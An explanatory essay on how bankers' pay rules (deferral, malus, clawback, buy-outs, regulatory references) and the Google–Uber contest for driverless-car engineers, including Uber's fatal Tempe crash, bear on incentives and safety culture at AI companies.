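About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct. According to Egan and colleagues' 2016 draft, 44% of those who do are working in the industry again within a year. So about 72 of every 100 advisers who misbehave either keep their jobs or soon find new ones in the industry. Advisers with a record are five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

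Their new employers could easily have found out, because American regulators publish advisers' disciplinary histories online. Dismissed advisers tended to join less reputable firms and take a pay cut of about 10%, so their records did count against them. But enough firms were willing to hire them anyway, perhaps because those firms' customers seldom checked the records. Publishing records of misconduct therefore does not ensure that employers act on them.

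These advisers were not stars whom firms were bidding for, so the study cannot show whether employers forgive more in someone they badly want or check more carefully before spending millions.

### Whether working in a bank makes people dishonest

The two studies above do not show whether banks attract people who behave badly or change the people they hire. In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Michel Maréchal, one of the economists who ran an experiment on bankers, called this the key question.

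In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online. Participants knew before each toss which side would win. Each win was worth about $20, so anyone could claim about $200 by reporting ten wins. Participants were paid only if their reported winnings were at least as high as those of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

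Before tossing the coin, some participants answered questions about their work at the bank and the others about their everyday lives. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but a group of honest people should win about half their tosses.

| Questions before the tosses | Winning tosses reported | Share of losing tosses reported as wins, if honest tosses win exactly half the time |
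|---|---|---|
| About everyday life | 51.6% | 3% |
| About working at the bank | 58.2% | 16% |

People from other industries did not become less honest when reminded of their jobs. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the bank's culture encouraged dishonesty when employees thought of themselves as bankers, not that the employees were especially dishonest people.

The evidence was fairly weak. With about 64 people in each group, chance alone typically produces a gap of 2.8 percentage points, and the observed gap was 6.6 points, a little over twice that.

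Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with more people and did not get the same result. They tested 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 employees of a bank in Asia, according to Inverse. Reminding them of their work had no significant effect on their honesty. At the Asian bank, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 1.3 points, so an effect as large as the original one would have been easy to detect.

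Cohn and his co-authors replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to take part. They have a point. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. Together, the two results suggest that cultures differ between banks, and they give little support to the idea that banking itself makes people dishonest.

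Neither experiment varied pay or competition for staff. An AI company could adapt the design by asking some researchers about their shares and others about their weekends, and then having both groups judge the same ambiguous safety result. If the first group judged it more leniently, that would be direct evidence that money affects researchers' judgement.

### Making bankers wait for their money

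After the crisis, regulators tried to make bankers' pay depend on how their decisions turned out. The simplest method is to defer part of the bonus, in money or shares, for several years so that the bank can cancel it if the work turns out badly. British regulators call this cancellation "malus".

Holding back part of each bonus gives a trader a reason to worry about rare events. If the bank in the earlier example holds back half of each bonus for five years, a trader whose insurance business fails in the fifth year loses £2 million from the previous four bonuses as well as that year's bonus.

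Paying people in shares does not seem to be enough to make them careful. Employees owned about a third of Bear Stearns, an American investment bank that collapsed in 2008, and they lost most of that money. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives had more wealth tied to the share price. This counts against the argument that AI researchers with large shareholdings will prevent disasters to protect their own wealth. Malus is better targeted, because it takes money from the people who made the mistake rather than from every shareholder.

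Since 2014 British rules have also allowed banks to claw back bonuses for up to seven years after awarding them. In 2015 regulators allowed an extension to ten years for senior managers if an investigation was still open. Recovering money is harder than withholding it, because the banker may have spent it and the bank may have to sue her.

#### How buy-outs got round both

A banker who resigned usually forfeited her deferred bonuses, and her new bank often replaced them with awards that didn't depend on how her old deals turned out. Suppose she forfeits £900,000, her new bank replaces all of it, and a year later one of her old deals goes badly wrong. Her old bank could have cancelled the £900,000 if she had stayed, but it can't cancel the replacement, and her new bank didn't lose money on the deal. A banker who suspects that one of her deals will fail therefore has a strong reason to change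 jobs, in addition to the advantage of leaving before anyone can judge her work.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, considered several solutions, and its *Buy-outs of variable remuneration* (2016) explains why it rejected the more drastic ones. Banks warned that a ban on buy-outs would put Britain at a disadvantage unless other countries did the same. The PRA could also have required banks to keep paying deferred bonuses, subject to malus, to people who had left. But the bonuses would then have given no one a reason to stay, and banks would have had to pay leavers whom no rival would have compensated.

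The PRA decided instead to let the old bank reduce the award that the new bank had paid. Its final rules cover buy-outs agreed since 1 January 2017 and work like this:

1. The banker asks her old bank for a statement of her unvested bonuses and the conditions attached to them.
2. The new bank can replace those bonuses, but cannot pay more than the total on the statement.
3. The new bank tells the old one about the buy-out.
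4. If the old bank later finds misconduct, a serious error or a serious failure of risk management, it decides how much she should lose and sends the new bank a reduction notice.
5. The new bank cancels or reclaims that amount.

The PRA saw that a large bank might use this power to frighten staff out of joining a competitor. Its proposal therefore required the old bank to explain its reasons, let the banker respond, and treat former employees as it treats current ones. The banker could sue for damages if the old bank broke the rules, and her new employer could ask the PRA for permission to ignore a clearly unfair decision. Under the final rules, a fall in the old bank's profits does not justify a reduction on its own.

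The rules bind only banks that the PRA regulates, so a trader who moves from London to a New York bank or a hedge fund can still escape the consequences of her mistakes.

#### References that follow a banker

A banker who moves can escape a bad record as well as a loss of money. Employers tend to give bland references because a critical one might lead to a lawsuit or make it harder to get rid of someone. Since March 2017, British banks filling certain jobs have had to obtain regulatory references covering the candidate's last six years of work. Former employers must disclose relevant disciplinary findings on a standard form and update the reference if they discover something serious after the banker has left.

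References are hard to write for people who resign before an investigation has finished, because leaving out the allegation lets a guilty person escape and including it can ruin an innocent one. British regulators revised their guidance in April 2026, but the law firm Reed Smith says companies must still use their own judgement about whether to include an allegation. The revised guidance also asks former employers to reply within four weeks instead of six.

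### The British rules since 2025

In October 2025 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, relaxed the rules on deferring bonuses. Banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. The rules apply to "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions could seriously affect the bank, although some with lower pay or small bonuses are exempt.

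The change matters most for senior managers, some of whom previously had to wait seven years to receive their full bonus. The following example assumes a £1 million bonus and the minimum deferral.

| | Strictest earlier rule | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | £400,000 | £532,000 |
| Deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| When the deferred part vests | Equal instalments in years 3 to 7 | Equal instalments in years 1 to 4 |
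| Still unvested after two and a half years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| Still unvested after four and a half years | £360,000 | Nothing |

The PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025) justifies the four-year period with data on how long problems take to emerge. In recent years, 70% of the bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decision that caused them, and less than half within three. So at least a fifth emerged during the fourth year, when the manager in the example has only £117,000 left to lose from that bonus. The other 30% emerged after the whole bonus would have vested.

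The PRA points to other safeguards. It expects banks to freeze all of a person's unvested awards while they investigate her, and they can also cut awards from later years. Clawback remains in force. After a bad outcome, banks must now also consider cutting the pay of more senior managers.

Competition for staff was one reason for relaxing the rules. Most other countries with such rules have shorter deferral periods, and the PRA expects the change to help British banks attract and keep talented people. Britain had already abolished its cap on bonuses in October 2023, and large banks have since proposed making bonuses a much larger share of pay, according to ISS, a firm that advises shareholders. So a country that acts alone in restricting pay faces much the same pressure as a company that does so.

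British regulators may soon relax other checks too. Banks have to certify every year that staff in certain roles are fit to do their jobs. On 22 October 2026 the PRA and FCA proposed ending this requirement for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Employers would still have to check that staff are suitable, but for most staff they would report a disciplinary case to the regulator only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal. The FCA accepts that this might leave regulators with less information. The final rules are due in the first half of 2027.

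### What AI companies could copy

AI researchers already wait for much of their pay because it comes as unvested shares, which they forfeit if they leave, however good their work. A researcher who resigns in protest therefore loses those shares, while one who hides a bad test result can collect them all by staying. A company could change this by adding a malus clause to its share awards, which would let it cancel unvested shares for misconduct. It could also let people who leave over safety keep their shares, subject to the same clause.

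It is hard to decide when to use the clause. A trading loss appears in a bank's accounts, usually next to the name of the trader or desk responsible. But if an AI model helps thousands of people commit fraud, nobody may ever add up the damage, and hundreds of employees will have worked on the model.

Penalising conduct would make more sense than penalising harm. British banks can already cancel pay for misconduct, and an AI company can often tell from its records whether someone skipped a required test or altered its result. For decisions that many people shared, the rule on managers further up the chain is a better model than a search for one culprit. It would also put some of the risk on executives who ignore warnings.

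AI companies would also need to know how long to defer pay. The PRA could choose four years because it had compared the dates of decisions with the dates when problems emerged. No AI regulator has published such a comparison, and a period long enough to reveal a failed safeguard might be far too short to reveal a flaw that appears only in rare situations. Companies could start recording both dates now.

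Even a well-designed clause would achieve little if a rival's buy-out award replaced whatever the researcher stood to lose, so companies would need something like the PRA's reduction notices. An agreement between competitors to limit such awards might break competition law, as the no-poach agreements did, so legislators would need to set the rules. The law would have to cover the main bidders, and a British rule alone would not apply to a researcher who moved between two companies in California.

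Such a rule would also give a former employer power over a researcher's money for years after she left. The hypothetical researcher who forfeits $18 million and has it replaced by a rival could lose it again if her old company accused her of mishandling information. OpenAI's exit agreements show that an AI company may use pay that former staff have already earned to keep them quiet. A version for AI companies would need an independent body to hear appeals, and it should protect anyone who reports a danger to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

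Bank employees in sensitive roles work under a regulator's conduct rules, and American financial advisers need a licence. AI researchers have no licence, register or common rules for a reference to report on. If former employers had to send references anyway, OpenAI would give its version of the October 2026 dismissals to the next employers of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, even though the three dispute it. The American advisers' records also suggest that a careless company might hire people despite bad references.

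The lesson about the standing of risk controllers is probably the easiest to apply, because a company can act on it without cooperation from rivals. It can pay its head of safety as much as its most valuable researchers, let her report directly to the board, and give her the authority to delay a release. Outsiders could then check how often she has used that authority and how often someone has overruled her, without having to measure harm.

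## The contest for driverless-car engineers at Google and Uber

About ten years before Meta's offers to AI researchers, Google and Uber competed for the few engineers who could build driverless cars. The contest made some of them rich and led to a lawsuit over stolen files. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, and federal investigators blamed the crash partly on Uber's safety culture. There is little evidence that poaching weakened that culture.

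### Google's bonus plan

In 2010 Google tied the pay of some engineers on its driverless-car project to the project's value, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Independent. On top of their salaries, these engineers received bonuses and equity in the project. Google set these awards aside for several years, then multiplied them by a figure based on the project's latest valuation and paid out some or all of the result.

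In late 2015, one engineer had four years of awards multiplied by 16. At that rate, hypothetical awards of $500,000 would have become $8 million. Two people familiar with the plan called the payouts "F-you money".

An engineer who left before the payout risked losing a fortune, far more than one who left afterwards. Departures rose in 2016. Chris Urmson, who had led the project, left that August and later co-founded the driverless-vehicle company Aurora. Bryan Salesky started Argo AI, which soon raised $1 billion from Ford. Other early members of the team founded Otto, which worked on driverless trucks.

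Money was only part of the reason engineers left Google's project. Some were frustrated by slow progress, doubted the project's new leader or wanted to start their own companies. The payouts made it easier for them to leave. They also came too early, because the awards grew when the project reached technical milestones, years before it could offer a commercial service. When the project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016, it moved everyone to a uniform pay structure.

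One view of the AI bidding war is that people who no longer need their jobs will speak up more. Google's driverless-car engineers provide little evidence on whether this holds when engineers think a product is dangerous. The best-known ones with reason to be dissatisfied left and started competitors, and their reported complaints were about speed and leadership.

### Levandowski and the stolen files

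Anthony Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and became one of the car project's leading engineers. He left in 2016 to found Otto, and Uber bought the company seven months later, reportedly for less than $1 billion (Fortune, 2017). Uber put him in charge of its driverless-car unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG).

Levandowski had downloaded thousands of the project's files to his laptop while preparing to leave Google, as he later admitted to the Department of Justice. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. A judge ordered that evidence be handed over, but Levandowski invoked his right not to incriminate himself, and Uber fired him that May.

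The companies settled on 9 February 2018, after four days of testimony. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million, and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software, according to Fortune (2018). Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, still denied that Waymo's secrets had reached Uber. He conceded that some Waymo employees might have improperly recruited colleagues to Otto and left with Google files.

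Prosecutors charged Levandowski in August 2019 with 33 counts, one for each document. He pleaded guilty to one count, over a weekly progress update that he agreed to value at between $550,000 and $1.5 million, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2020). In August 2020 Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Alsup feared that a lighter punishment would encourage "every future brilliant engineer" to do the same, according to The Ghana Report's *He gets 18 months in prison for stealing Google files*. Levandowski faced a separate $179 million judgment in favour of his former employer, according to Trading Secrets. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving his sentence.

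Waymo had much stronger evidence than xAI later had against OpenAI, because it could cite the downloads. Engineers may have learned from the case not to take files, which would still leave them free to use what they remember.

A former Uber employee's lawyer alleged in a letter that the company used covert communications to avoid leaving evidence for lawsuits and to gather competitors' secrets. Axios' *Here's the ex-Uber employee's letter that delayed the Waymo trial* (2017) reports that in court the employee backed away from the claim that he knew of such tactics against Waymo. A company that fears lawsuits over its recruits has a reason to write less down, which would make safety problems harder to trace. Nobody has shown that this happened with ATG's safety records.

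### Miller's warning

Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, had worked on Google's cars. On 13 March 2018 he emailed ATG head Eric Meyhofer, ATG software vice president Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email that December.

Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that some of the backup drivers seemed poorly trained. Smart Cities Dive reports that the drivers had to take control every one to three miles. Miller also complained that Uber had been slow to investigate incidents, including one in which a car drove along a pavement. According to Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death*, he wrote that similar behaviour at Waymo might have grounded the entire fleet for weeks. He wanted everyone on the project, including the drivers, to have the authority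 to ground the fleet, and more staff to have access to incident reports, according to Packt Hub.

Miller's crash figures are hard to reconcile with the official ones. He implied that about 14 cars were damaged in February alone, but investigators later counted 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the fatal crash, including 33 in which another vehicle hit Uber's. The official count covers only cars that were driving themselves, so Miller may have included damage from when people were driving. His complaints about the backup drivers are better supported, because the investigators found similar problems.

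He sent the email just before leaving for another job, according to Gizmodo Australia. Uber had only five days to act on it. Whistleblowers often suffer retaliation, so this was a relatively safe time to write it. The new job may have helped him to speak, but he may also have raised the same problems earlier without anyone publishing what he said.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March, one of Uber's modified Volvos was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles an hour. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The only person in the car, a backup driver, was streaming a television programme on her phone.

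In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents for the American government, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
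| 5.6 to 1.2 | It switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions each time |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

Uber's engineers had not programmed the system to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, even though operators routinely encountered them. The one-second delay gave false alarms time to clear and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if braking could prevent a crash entirely, so it did not brake hard to reduce the force of this one.

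Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking turned on. The car avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three.

#### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also listed three contributing failures by ATG, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: ATG had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to stop them from trusting the automation too much. Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed.

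Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. Its head of operations was responsible for assessing those risks in addition to his other duties, but he had no experience in safety management. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The operator in the Tempe crash had driven the route 73 times and had won an award for her performance in late 2017. On the night of the crash, she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

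Until the autumn of 2017, a second person in each Uber test car recorded unusual events. Uber then gave operators a simpler tablet and had one person do both jobs. The change let Uber run more test cars, but it also removed someone who might have seen Herzberg or told the operator to put her phone away.

### Did the competition for engineers cause this?

None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions engineers' pay, recruitment or departures. The argument that competition for engineers contributed to the crash relies mainly on an investigation by Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit and read internal documents.

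Bonuses are the most direct link. Several sources said that some employees earned them for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. One former engineer said that "everything that drives bad behaviors was the bonus structure". This resembles Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which employers who compete for talent reward visible output at the expense of careful work. Uber replied that only a few people had such bonuses and that it had since ended them. Nobody has published who they were, or whether they made any of the decisions that mattered in the Tempe crash.

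High pay may also have made managers afraid to show that the project was in trouble. Directors earned around $1 million a year and senior engineers more than $400,000, and insiders said ATG's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would close the unit. But losing their jobs should have frightened them less if rivals were eager to hire them. Their fear may have had more to do with their reputations, or with how few companies wanted the managers of a failed project.

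Poaching may have left the unit badly led as well. Uber gained a star engineer, Levandowski, but lost him within a year. Meyhofer, who replaced him, understood hardware much better than software, according to an engineer who had worked closely with him. Fortune (2018) reported that many engineers were leaving even before the crash. Those who remained in Pittsburgh and San Francisco distrusted each other, and one team might not know that another had disabled a feature.

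The decisions that made the crash more likely mostly had other explanations.

| Decision | Reasons given | Possible link to competition for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Put one operator in each car | To run more cars | None known |
| Switch off Volvo's braking | Its radar could interfere with Uber's, and the two systems might give conflicting commands | None known |
| Limit emergency braking by Uber's own system | To avoid false alarms, and perhaps to make the ride smoother | Milestone bonuses, and managers' fear for their jobs |
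| Give the head of operations the safety manager's duties | None given | Turnover among leaders |

The smoother ride mattered because ATG planned to take Khosrowshahi on a demonstration ride around April 2018. In November 2017 its product team set a target of one "bad experience" per ride for a later public demonstration. Two days afterwards, engineers announced they were turning off emergency braking and hard swerving. They argued that sudden moves could endanger other drivers, but some insiders thought the wish to impress Khosrowshahi played a part.

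Uber also judged progress by how far its cars drove without human help, and later admitted that this measure had created "perverse incentives". The project looked worse when an operator took over too often. Companies can set bad targets and rush demonstrations even when they pay their engineers little.

Arizona did little to counter this pressure. Its oversight committee for driverless cars met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, and officials had collected no safety information from the companies.

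The most serious problem for the poaching explanation is that Uber was far behind Waymo. A company in that position has a reason both to bid for its rival's engineers and to rush its tests. Poaching and weak safety could then appear together without either causing the other.

#### The comparison with Waymo

Waymo drew on the same small pool of engineers, paid some of them enormous bonuses and lost several of its leaders. According to Miller, it was still much quicker than Uber to stop testing when something went wrong. Waymo now reports 0.02 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.22. So large payouts and frequent departures did not prevent Waymo from eventually running a safe service.

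Google's project had not always been careful, though. The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018) describes crashes in its early days, before the departures of 2016. Waymo also had a long lead and a rich parent company, so it could be patient. Because the two companies differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot establish how much harm the competition for engineers did. That would require knowing how ATG's staff were paid and what each of them did when a safety problem came up.

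### What Uber changed, and who brought the knowledge

Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. By then the NTSB could list many changes:

- Each car had two operators again, and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after engineers had moved Uber's radar to another frequency.
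- Uber's system expected pedestrians outside crosswalks, remembered where they had been and braked even if it could only soften a crash.
- Any employee could report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The engineers solved the radar problem within nine months, which suggests that ATG could have kept Volvo's braking on all along if it had made this a priority.

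The last change resembles what Miller had asked for. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports Uber's statement that its internal safety review had included the information from his email. Miller had brought Waymo's stricter standard with him when he changed employers, as supporters of job mobility would hope, but he lacked the authority to impose it.

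After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department and hired people with more than 20 years of experience in safety management to lead it, including one who had worked in aviation safety. These recruits also brought knowledge from previous employers, and they had far more power than Miller to use it. Some of what they taught was already known in the industry. SAE International, an engineering association, had published guidelines on training and supervising test operators in March 2015, three years before Herzberg died.

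Miller became chief safety officer at a company that develops driver-assistance systems for lorries. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) reports that in this role he publicly criticised the industry's habit of judging safety by miles driven. The NTSB's report also let every competitor study Uber's mistakes without hiring anyone. But other companies were slow to disclose their own practices. By late 2019, 62 developers had permits to test in California, while only 16 developers nationwide had sent federal regulators a voluntary report on their approach to safety.

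Insiders disagreed about how much ATG's culture had changed. In a leaked staff survey, employees felt good about the safety of their cars but said they were stressed, and some who spoke to Business Insider doubted that the company had fixed its underlying problems. Uber expected to complete its new safety management system in 2024. In December 2020 it sold ATG to Aurora, which Urmson had co-founded after leaving Google.
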